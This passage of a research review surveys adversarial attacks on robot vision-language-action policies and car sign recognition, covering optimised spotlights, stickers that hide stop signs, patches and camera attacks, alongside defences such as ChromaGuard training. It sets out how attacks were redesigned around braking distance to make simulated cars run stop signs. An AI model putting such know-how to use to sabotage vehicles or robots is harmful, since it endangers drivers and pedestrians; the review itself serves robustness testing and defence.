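| LIBERO suite | SmolVLA, normal light | SmolVLA, random spotlight | SmolVLA, searched spotlight | OpenVLA, normal light | OpenVLA, searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 84.0% | 1.6% |
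| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 54.8% | 10.4% |

Random spotlights accounted for most of the points that SmolVLA lost under the searched light: 66 of 81 on the Spatial suite, 82 of 89 on Object, and 36 of 58 on the long tasks. An attacker could therefore stop this version of SmolVLA with almost any spotlight in the permitted range and would have little need for an optimiser. In the 2024 patch attacks on OpenVLA, by contrast, nearly all of the loss came from the search.

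From this, Watanabe and colleagues infer that current VLA models are "poorly generalized" rather than especially vulnerable to sophisticated attacks. They argue that any attack may succeed against a model that fails under small changes to its surroundings. SmolVLA's results under these lights fit that explanation. The patch results fit it less well, because those failures depended on a search. They did not report results for OpenVLA under random spotlights, so the spotlight search might have mattered more for that model.

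Watanabe and colleagues' random spotlights could take any hue at any level of saturation, although they describe the change as a slight shift in lighting. A uniform draw from that range produces a strongly coloured light, such as a green or purple beam, about half the time. Household bulbs are mostly white or yellowish, so the random-spotlight results are weak evidence that SmolVLA would fail under ordinary lamps in a kitchen. Limiting the spotlights to the colours and strengths of household bulbs would have tested ordinary generalisation better.

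The simulator's shadows and reflections complicate the comparison further. LIBERO normally leaves them off, and SmolVLA trained without them, but Watanabe and colleagues turned them on for every test, including those in normal light. SmolVLA still scored 81.2% in normal light, so it could handle the shadows from the normal lights. A spotlight close to the table would cast different and probably stronger shadows. A policy trained on real images, unlike SmolVLA, would have seen many shadows in training. Watanabe and colleagues did not test shadows or reflections separately, so nobody knows how much of the drop in performance came from them.

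The altered rendering seems to have lowered OpenVLA's scores even in normal light. OpenVLA averages 76.5% over the four LIBERO suites with nothing changed. The three suites in the table average 67.9%, and even a perfect score on the fourth would raise the average only to 75.9%.

### The spotlight on a real arm

The spotlight attack also worked on hardware. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA and π0.5 on demonstrations with an SO-101 arm and two cameras, and left automatic exposure and white balance on throughout. They generated candidate red, green and blue spotlights in the simulator and kept the one that most reduced the real robot's performance. SmolVLA's success rate at putting a red ball in a bin fell from 67.5% to 0% over 40 trials per condition, and π0.5's fell from 77.5% to 25%. When the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 78.8%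 to 21.3% over 80 trials, and π0.5's fell from 47.5% to 18.8%. These policies had no defense against the attack, and training with more varied images made them more resistant.

Cowling's dim room did not measurably harm the performance of the same two models on the same kind of arm, also with automatic exposure. The difference is probably due to what a camera can correct. Suppose a spotlight makes half the table four times as bright and leaves the other half unchanged. The average brightness rises 2.5 times, so a camera that holds the average constant cuts its exposure by that factor. The lit half then appears 1.6 times as bright as before and the unlit half only 0.4 times as bright, so a cup outside the beam looks darker even though the light on it has not changed. White balance has a similar limit, because under a nearly pure red light there is almost no blue for the camera to amplify.

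These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that a camera's automatic controls do not protect a policy from every change of light. Watanabe and colleagues did not try random spotlights on the real arm, so we can't tell how much the search contributed there. Testing an ordinary white desk lamp in the same position would also have been useful, since it too lights only part of the table and robots are much more likely to encounter one.

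A simulated lighting test would be easier to trust if the tester had run the same policy under the same lighting in simulation and on a real robot. *REALM* (2025) made such paired comparisons for five kinds of change, using three VLA models, seven tasks and nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts. The policies' progress in the simulator correlated strongly with their progress on the real robot. For lighting, the tester would also need to record the camera's settings, because otherwise a match at one brightness might not hold at another.

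Results on vision-language models, which describe images but don't move anything, show why such pairing matters. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a search to place a coloured triangle of light on photographs. This lowered the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, from 93–98% to 11–36%. An earlier attack that imitates natural light lowered it by at most three percentage points.

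Zhao and colleagues then projected real triangles of light onto objects and counted the misclassified frames in short example videos. OpenAI's CLIP had lost the most accuracy in the digital test, but it misclassified frames less often under the real beam than some of the other models did. EVA-CLIP had lost the least accuracy but was among the models that made more errors under the real beam. With so few examples, the reversal could be chance, but a tester can't yet assume that the model most resistant to digitally added light will also be most resistant to a real beam.

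## Does a fooled vision model make the whole system fail?

Zhao and colleagues counted misclassified frames, but a robot can misclassify many frames and still finish its task. The navigation agent tested by Chen and colleagues often did so with the patched television. A *component-level failure* is a wrong output from one part of a system, such as a detector that misses a stop sign in one frame. A *system-level failure* is a wrong result for the whole system, such as a car that drives past the stop line. Early studies of attacks on driving measured only component-level failures, and researchers have argued since 2017 about what those results mean for real cars.

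### Stop signs at different distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that printed patterns could threaten a moving car. They altered photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss them, then photographed prints of the altered and unaltered versions from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by one of their three methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They also drove towards a real sign with altered prints attached. In one case the detector mistook a print for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise it handled altered and unaltered prints about equally well. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote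 over recent frames.

Nobody had optimised these patterns for more than one view, and Lu and colleagues left open whether a better method could produce patterns that work from most distances. One of their results suggested that it might, since a coarser pattern, made to fool a classifier, did more harm at 1.5 metres than at half a metre.

In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised black and white stickers over photographs taken from many distances and angles (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). On a real stop sign, the stickers fooled a classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. But a classifier only labels an image already cropped to the sign, and a car needs a detector that finds the sign in the whole scene. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by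 physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that ordinary detectors still found these signs.

Both teams then attacked detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, succeeded on real signs only with drastic changes to the whole face of the sign, and small stickers rarely worked. The Faster R-CNN detector found their most extreme sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary sign nearby. At close range against the sky, it still found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames.

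The sticker team had more success when they extended their method to YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), two stickers hid a stop sign from the detector in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. These results refuted the claim that printed patterns cannot fool a detector, but they didn't show that a car would fail to stop.

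### A patch 40 times too small

Distance is a bigger problem for patches seen from the air. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study by the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested patches against detectors trained mostly on aerial and satellite images. The patches worked well in digital tests. One detector's accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 with a large optimised patch and to 0.27 with a random one. The team then printed patches, fixed some to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground, and filmed them from a drone that flew mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

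The printed patches still caused false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing alone had not ruined them. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that they failed because of the change in scale. In a digital test, shrinking one patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. In satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represents a square 48 metres wide, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide, one-fortieth of that width. They had optimised only one patch for changes of scale, and only between half and double size.

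They conclude that the real-world threat of adversarial examples may be overstated. The result is good evidence that a digital success rate can't replace a physical test. It is weaker evidence about what a careful attacker could do, because the optimiser didn't account for how large the patches would appear to the drone. It also applies only to the detector, since no larger system acted on the detector's output.

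### From missed frames to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) traced how detection errors affected the rest of the car's system. They printed full-size signs from earlier attacks and filmed them at the roadside from distances of 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, then made a simulated car's detector miss signs at the corresponding rates.

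Behind the detector, the car had a *tracker*, which links detections across frames so that one missed frame does not erase an object. With one common setting, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. A planner then decides where the car should stop, and a controller brakes. The car must still be tracking the sign at its braking distance, which for speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ is

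$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. Hiding the sign only when the car is closer than that is useless to an attacker, because the car will either already be braking or be unable to stop in time. The 63.5% outdoor result for stickers came from frames taken within about 9 metres.

These are the shares of frames in which two detectors found the sign:

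| Distance | YOLO v2, plain sign | YOLO v2, attacked sign | YOLO v3, plain sign | YOLO v3, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |

At 30 mph, the car with YOLO v3 must still be tracking the sign when the car is 15 metres away from it. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector misses the attacked sign in 9.6% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million. If an attack hid the sign in 98% of frames, that chance would be 89%.

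None of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective one hid the sign from YOLO v2 in an average of 71.2% of frames across nine stretches of road. That figure overstates the attack's effect on the detector, because YOLO v2 also could not find a plain sign in the five stretches beyond 20 metres. A sign with no attack would score 66.4% on the same measure, so the stickers added about five points, all within 10 metres of the car.

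The zero violations also need some qualification. Wang and colleagues ran each setting ten times, and if the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would still show no violations about a tenth of the time. Their simulation dropped detections independently in each frame, but real misses probably cluster, which would make six in a row more likely. Their later comparisons cover only settings where the car always stopped for a plain sign, and they leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, so the car may sometimes have run plain signs in those settings.

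### An attack designed around the car

The same paper then shows how an attacker could do better. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over a wide range of apparent sign sizes, treating each size as equally common. But a sign looks small for most of a car's approach and grows quickly only at the end. For a real sign of width $L$, a focal length $f$ and a camera taking $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per unit of apparent size $s$ is

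$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

A sign therefore spends four times as many frames near a given size as near twice that size. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes in these proportions and considered only distances between the car's braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find a plain sign. The redesigned attacks produced these results:

| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
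|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | left out | left out |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | left out |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks had caused no violations in any of these settings, so the redesigned attacks raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The 10% for YOLO v5 needed a further change to the pattern. Counting the frames in which the sign is hidden also ranks the attacks wrongly. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original attack on YOLO v2, but it caused a violation in every run at 35 mph because the detector missed the sign before the car had to brake.

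With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², even the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations at 35 mph, in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The car would need 36 metres to stop from that speed, and at that range YOLO v5 detects even a plain sign in only a quarter to a half of frames. Some of these violations might have happened without an attack.

Wang and colleagues also simulated pedestrians wearing a patterned T-shirt. An existing pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and their redesign raised this to 82%. So the earlier failure to cause stop-sign violations doesn't mean that component-level attacks are generally harmless. But the collision results include no ordinary shirt for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

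### Four cars on a rooftop

Manufacturers do not publish their sign-recognition models, so attacks have to be developed on other models and then transfer to the cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, tested this on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used three published attacks, each built separately on two detectors, to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, which gave 30 combinations of attack and recognition function. They tested each combination in three drives.

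The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. In the other two combinations, the attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, although neither had transferred to more than half of its targets in its original paper. That car's stop-sign function therefore seems easier to fool than many academic detectors, even though the same attacks failed against its speed-limit function.

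The two averages measure different things because the 51.6% comes mostly from single frames and the 6.67% from whole drives. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the dashboard showed the sign at the right moment, so their test covers sign recognition but not whether the car would have braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US sales of such systems, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and models from the same brand may use different software.

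### One chance or every chance

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory after the signs were hidden, which may explain part of the result. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. In every trial, those three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. This *spatial memorisation* lasts until the car passes the sign's position, far longer than the few seconds for which a tracker retains an object.

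Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign during its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because one detection puts the sign in memory. To make the car register a sign that doesn't exist, it has to succeed only once:

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With five chances, the results are:

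| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Inventing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77% | almost 100% |

A component-level score of 50% can therefore mean that an attack will almost certainly fail or almost certainly succeed, depending on the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to an earlier attack that can either hide a sign or make the detector see one that isn't there. When the attacker had the detector's weights, the formula predicted success rates of 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for inventing one, although the hiding version fooled more individual frames. They tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the higher predicted rate for invented signs still needs to be tested on commercial vehicles.

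The formula assumes the chances are independent. If a pattern that works at one distance also works at all the others, both probabilities equal $x$. Real patterns probably fall between these extremes.

The car's speed also affects whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave the car six times as long to detect the sign as it would have had at 30 mph. If a car has four chances to detect the sign at 30 mph, it has 24 at 5 mph. An attack with an 80% probability of preventing detection at each chance would then hide the sign throughout 41% of drives at 30 mph, but only 0.5% at 5 mph. Some attacks that failed on the rooftop might therefore work at normal road speeds.

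Memory also can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the stop-sign function that two attacks defeated does have memory. The patterns may have failed to transfer to most of the cars' detectors.

### Robots without a tracker

A vision-language-action (VLA) model may have no separate tracker or planner to correct an error, so a patch that changes the model's output also changes how the arm moves. Studies of attacks on VLA models usually measure whether the robot finishes its task, which accounts for any recovery along the way. They therefore avoid the objection to early driving studies, which only counted errors in individual frames, though most of their results come from simulators.

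A robot arm can still recover if the patch leaves its view in time. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using the patch attack by Xu and colleagues on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. With the patch in view throughout, success on the long tasks fell from 91% to 9%, while with a random patch it was 80%. They then repeated the episodes, removed the patch after a set time and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left.

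An arm might fail after the patch is gone because the patch had blocked its view or because it had made large errors. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues ran the same episodes with a random patch, with random movement errors as large as those the optimised patch had caused, and with errors of that size that always pointed the same way. The table gives the share of long-task episodes that the policy could still complete. Time runs from the point at which the patch first clearly changed the arm's movements:

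| Patch removed after | Optimised patch | Random patch | Random errors | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Two seconds of the optimised patch did far more lasting harm than two seconds of equally large errors. The result was similar in a second set of tasks, where recovery was 39.3% after the optimised patch and 85.4% to 93.3% after the other disturbances. Wu and colleagues do not know why the optimised errors are so much harder to undo.

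In a car with spatial memorisation, an early detection protects against later misses. The arm has no such protection. Once the patch has moved the hand to the wrong side of the table, the hand doesn't move back even when the camera's view is clear again. A defence that spots and removes patches would therefore have to act within a second or two, much as a car has to detect a sign while it still has room to brake.

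No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the policy ran out of steps, so some of the arms might have finished with more time. The cup-fetching robot, for example, could still bring the cup, but late. Wu and colleagues pasted a digital patch at a fixed place in both camera images, whereas a printed patch would shift in the image as the wrist camera moved. They also tested only one kind of attack on two related policies.

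These measurements were difficult to get right because a standard saved state in LIBERO leaves out the gripper's internal command and some details of the scene, so a resumed run can diverge from the original even when nothing else has changed. Wu and colleagues had to save these as well before replays matched. Other researchers who compare attacks by restarting LIBERO episodes also need to check that their replays match, or they may mistake a faulty restart for an effect of the attack.

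### The same demand for lighting tests

Lighting tests should meet the same standard. Li and colleagues scored their lamp attack by finished episodes, which measures failure of the whole navigation task, but their simulation left out automatic exposure, which can compensate for errors much as a tracker does. Watanabe and colleagues tested spotlights on a real robot arm and scored finished tasks with the cameras' automatic controls on, which makes their results better system-level evidence.

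Ordinary lighting may also be harder for a tracker to compensate for than many patches are. At 20 frames a second, a tracker that tolerates five missed frames in a row can bridge a quarter of a second of glare. But dusk affects every frame of the approach, so if it hides a sign at one chance to detect it, it will probably hide it at the next. If a detector fails on half of all dark streets, its probability of missing the sign throughout the approach is therefore closer to 50% than to the 3% that the formula gives for five independent chances.

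Neither driving study by Wang and colleagues can test the effect of ordinary darkness. They filmed the signs for the 2023 simulations on sunny days and tested the four commercial cars on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Driving the same cars past a plain stop sign at dusk, with the headlights on, would show how often ordinary darkness causes the failure, which 28 of the 30 attack combinations did not cause.

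## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to the other?

If a car's resistance to printed patterns showed how well it performs in the dark, nobody would need to repeat those drives at dusk. Likewise, the cup-fetching robot's owner may never see an optimised patch, but the robot's patch score would still be useful to her if policies that resist patches also tend to keep working when the lamp is off.

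Robustness to one kind of change may carry over to the other because a policy processes all its images with the same encoder. An encoder that overreacts to small changes might fail under both patches and glare. But an optimiser fits a patch to the weaknesses of one encoder, and ordinary lighting may never expose those weaknesses.

Researchers could test whether robustness carries over by scoring the same policies on adversarial patches and on ordinary changes, then checking whether the policies rank in the same order on both. They could also train a policy on one kind of change and test it on the other.

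### Ranking the same policies twice

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For $n$ policies, with $d_i$ the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here are four invented policies, with the percentage points that each change adds to their failure rates in two imaginary kitchens:

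| Invented policy | Optimised patch | Dim light, kitchen 1 | Dim light, kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +20 | +4 | +18 |
| Q | +40 | +9 | +5 |
| R | +60 | +7 | +4 |
| S | +80 | +15 | +9 |

The correlation between robustness to patches and robustness to dim light is 0.8 in kitchen 1 and −0.4 in kitchen 2. An owner who picks P for its resistance to patches makes the best choice for kitchen 1 but the worst for kitchen 2.

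Four policies are too few to tell these cases apart reliably. They can be ranked in 24 orders, four of which give a rank correlation of at least 0.8, so unrelated scores would correlate this strongly one time in six. With ten policies, the chance is below 1%, provided the policies are not closely related.

The table uses added failures because raw failure rates also reflect general skill. A policy that is bad at picking up cups will fail often under patches, in dim light and in every other test. Raw failure rates would then be correlated even if robustness to patches were unrelated to robustness to dim light.

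### Robot policies scored on both

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu and colleagues scored four VLA models on light, picture positions and object rotations, all chosen by search. The failure rates were:

| Policy | No change | Light | Picture on the table | Rotated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 34.5% | 63.8% | 88.0% |
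| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 83.0% |

The rank correlation between the light and picture results is 0.8. The failure rates with no change predict the picture results better, because they put the policies in exactly the same order as the picture test. Counting only the failures that each change adds, the correlation between light and pictures drops to 0.4.

The correlation between light and rotation is −0.6, although both are ordinary changes. So a good score on one ordinary change may not predict a good score on another. The pictures were everyday images, not optimised patterns, so the table can't show whether resistance to optimised patches goes with resistance to poor light.

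*Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested optimised patches alongside changes in brightness, blur and image noise. It used only two VLA models, each in a different simulator, so its results can't be used to calculate a rank correlation between the two kinds of change. The results also show how easily a patch test can fail to separate policies. Patches optimised with full access to the model made LLaRA fail 94.5% of the time and OpenVLA 100%. Patches optimised on the general-purpose models that these policies were developed from added only 3.4 percentage points to LLaRA's failure rate and nothing to OpenVLA's. If a patch makes every policy fail, or affects none of them, the policies can't be ranked by how well they resist it. Testers could avoid this by using patches of several sizes, since small patches may affect some policies more than others.

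Comparing results across studies is riskier, but one such comparison hints that the two kinds of robustness can differ. The patches of Xu and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate by 62 points but π0's by only 31. When Cui and colleagues moved the scene camera, π0 had almost no advantage, losing 34 points while OpenVLA-OFT lost 38.

Model rankings can also differ from one lighting test to another. *VLATest* (2024) changed brightness by as much as a factor of 20 and found OpenVLA the most robust of seven VLA models. OpenVLA completed 77.9% of the test cases it had passed in normal light, compared with 61% for all seven models together. In *LIBERO-Plus*, however, a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO did far worse under changed light than newer models. The two tests used different tasks, lighting ranges and comparison models. So even a patch score that predicted performance in one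 lighting test might not predict it in another.

With comparisons of only two to four policies, it remains an open question whether scores on optimised patches predict performance under ordinary change.

### Training against patches

Training experiments get around the shortage of policies, because a researcher can compare one policy before and after. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder on patched images and left the rest of the policy alone. With $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $v$ for a camera image and $v \oplus \delta$ for the same image with a patch, the training minimises the average of

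$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to what it was. The second pushes its output on a patched image towards the original output on the clean one, as if the patch weren't there. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA's failure rates were:

| Patch in view | Before training | After training |
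|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| 2024 attack on the size of action errors | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| 2024 attack on the hand's direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |

Training on patches from only one attack also reduced the harm from the two older attacks, so some robustness carries over between optimised patches. But on the long tasks, OpenVLA still failed at least 87% of the time under all three attacks.

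The noise result is more relevant to an ordinary kitchen. After training, a noise patch did almost no harm, which suggests that the encoder had learned to disregard an unfamiliar square in the picture. If it would also disregard a leaflet or a napkin, training against attacks would help even an owner whose robot is never attacked. But Xu and colleagues restarted their training patch from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder had already seen many patches close to noise, which weakens this evidence. They did not report tests with everyday objects, different light or a moved camera.

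### Training against attacks on the camera

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on the camera itself, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals or ultrasound. They simulated six such attacks in LIBERO, then trained four VLA models on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

OpenVLA gained the most. Its average success rate under the six attacks at medium strength rose from 27.7% to 50.9%, while its success rate without an attack fell from 76.5% to 73.7%. The retrained models were tested on the same six attacks used in their retraining, so the results can't show whether the training helps with anything else. Lu and colleagues describe the gain as robustness to out-of-distribution changes, meaning changes unlike those in the training data, but the attacks fit that description only relative to the original training data.

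Training against an attack helped more with some attacks than with others. OpenVLA's success rate rose only from 42.5% to 45.2% against projected light, but from almost zero to 44.4% against ultrasound, which disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture. A robot's wrist camera also produces blurred pictures when it moves quickly in a dim room. The policy receives only the picture, so training against the ultrasound attack could well help with ordinary motion blur. Running the retrained models on the blur tasks in *LIBERO-MOR* would show whether it does.

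Liu and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on the harmful conditions their searches had found. The failure rate fell from 45.5% to 24.3% with pictures on the table, from 12.3% to 6.3% under changed lighting, and from 85.8% to 56.8% with rotated objects. They did not train on one of these changes alone and test on the others, although their set-up would have suited that experiment.

### Training on ordinary changes

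Cui and colleagues did test a model on changes outside its training. They compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that Fei and colleagues had trained further on the altered scenes of *LIBERO-Plus*, which include new positions of the scene camera. These are the success rates, averaged over all five levels of each hardware change:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
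| Scene camera twisted | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera's field of view changed | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot's base moved | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Table raised or lowered | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| Camera and arm miscalibrated | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands sent at the wrong rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The training helped a great deal when the scene camera moved or twisted, but not with miscalibration or a wrong command rate. Cui and colleagues conclude that robustness learned from altered images does not transfer to faults that leave the images unchanged. This makes sense for a miscalibrated arm. The policy locates the cup correctly and outputs the right direction, but the arm moves in a slightly different one, and better image processing does not correct that error.

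Having the model output a target for the hand seems to solve the problem of miscalibration. X-VLA specifies where the hand should end up instead of how far it should move next, and miscalibration lowered its success rate only from 97.6% to 96.8%. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting its remaining error, whereas errors in separate small movements can add up.

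However, whether a fault is visible does not explain where robustness carried over in these results. Moving the wrist camera, the robot's base or the table also changes the picture, yet the further training barely affected the results for any of these changes. Among the changes that Cui and colleagues don't count as part of the training, only the field of view showed a gain, with success rising by about five points. A wider view makes everything look smaller, much as a more distant camera does, and the training had included different camera distances. Robustness seems to have carried over only to a change that produces pictures similar to those in the training. If that holds generally, training on altered scenes would give little protection against an optimised patch, which looks unlike any of those scenes.

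### A defence that taught the robot to ignore colour

Training on varied colours and brightness gave much broader protection against the spotlight attack of Watanabe and colleagues, but it also created a fault that did not show up in the usual tests. They first retrained SmolVLA on images with widely varied colours. The hue could shift to any other hue, saturation ranged from zero to four times normal, and brightness ranged from a fifth of normal to three times normal. Contrast and sharpness also varied.

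In simulation, this almost removed the effect of the spotlight found by search. Success went from 79.4% in normal light to 78.8% under the spotlight on the Spatial suite, from 89.8% to 93.2% on Object, and from 50.2% to 47.2% on the long tasks. The undefended policy's success rate had fallen to zero under the spotlight on all three.

Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the test images. The undefended policy's success fell from 81.2% to 0% on Spatial and from 89.4% to 10% on Object. The retrained policy scored 80.1% and 90.5% on the same grey images, about the same as with colour. It had stopped using colour, which was not apparent from its ordinary LIBERO scores because LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

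The training explains the loss. When a hue shift turns a red ball blue or green, the instruction still asks for the red ball, and the correct movement in the training data stays the same. Over many such images, a policy that relies on hue makes more errors than one that ignores it.

To preserve colour, Watanabe and colleagues developed ChromaGuard, which varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as broadly as before but never changes the hue. They tested all three versions of SmolVLA on the real arm, with a single red ball and with a choice between red and blue. The success rates were:

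| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Broad changes, including hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Both defences look equally good under the spotlight when there is only one ball. With two balls, the policy trained on shifted hues did worse in normal light than the undefended one. The hue-trained policy succeeded in 39 of 80 trials and picked up the wrong ball in 37 of its 41 failures, so it chose between the balls about as well as chance. An owner who tested the cup-fetching robot under many lamps but with a single cup would miss this fault until she asked for the red cup and got the blue one.

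None of ChromaGuard's four failures in normal light involved a wrong colour. It also coped fairly well with red and pink balls, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the properties its training had varied. It succeeded in 82.5% of those trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, compared with 65% and 20% for the undefended policy.

The breadth of the changes mattered. With narrower ranges of brightness and saturation, SmolVLA still never chose the wrong colour in normal light, but it succeeded in only 45% of trials under the spotlight. With brightness fixed as well as hue, it succeeded in 60%. Each variant had 40 trials, so the difference between the two could be chance, but both rates are far below ChromaGuard's 88.8%.

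ChromaGuard is also the best evidence so far that training on randomly drawn changes can protect a robot from a change found by search. Watanabe and colleagues present it as adversarial training, in which an optimiser would look for the most harmful version of each image. Searching at every step required too much computation, so they drew the changes at random. The training images contained no simulated coloured beam, yet the policy withstood one that a search had helped to choose. A new search against the policy trained with ChromaGuard might still find a more harmful beam.

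The benefit for colour recognition did not extend to π0.5. With two balls under the spotlight, ChromaGuard raised π0.5's success from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the defended model scored only 51.3% in normal light, and every failure was a wrong colour. The undefended π0.5 had already confused the colours, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect this confusion comes from its original training.

Watanabe and colleagues did not test the retrained policies against patches, so these results only show transfer from one change of light or colour to another. The version of SmolVLA that ignores colour might resist some patches better than ChromaGuard does, because it would miss any part of the pattern that depends on hue. If it did, a tester who compared only patch scores would prefer it, even though it can't tell a red cup from a blue one.

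## Who would attack a robot, and what fails in ordinary use?

A robot that withstands adversarial patches may still fail in poor light, so a tester with limited time needs to know whether the robot is more likely to encounter patches or poor light. The likelihood of a patch attack depends on whether someone who wants a robot to fail would choose a patch over an easier method. US road-safety records already describe crashes involving glare and fog, but they don't show how often such failures occur.

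### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by *action space*, meaning what an attacker is free to change. Some attackers must start from an object or image they did not choose, while others can make anything that looks normal to people or still does its job. The last column applies each category to the cup-fetching robot.

| Action space | Limit on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Possible version in a kitchen |
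|---|---|---|---|
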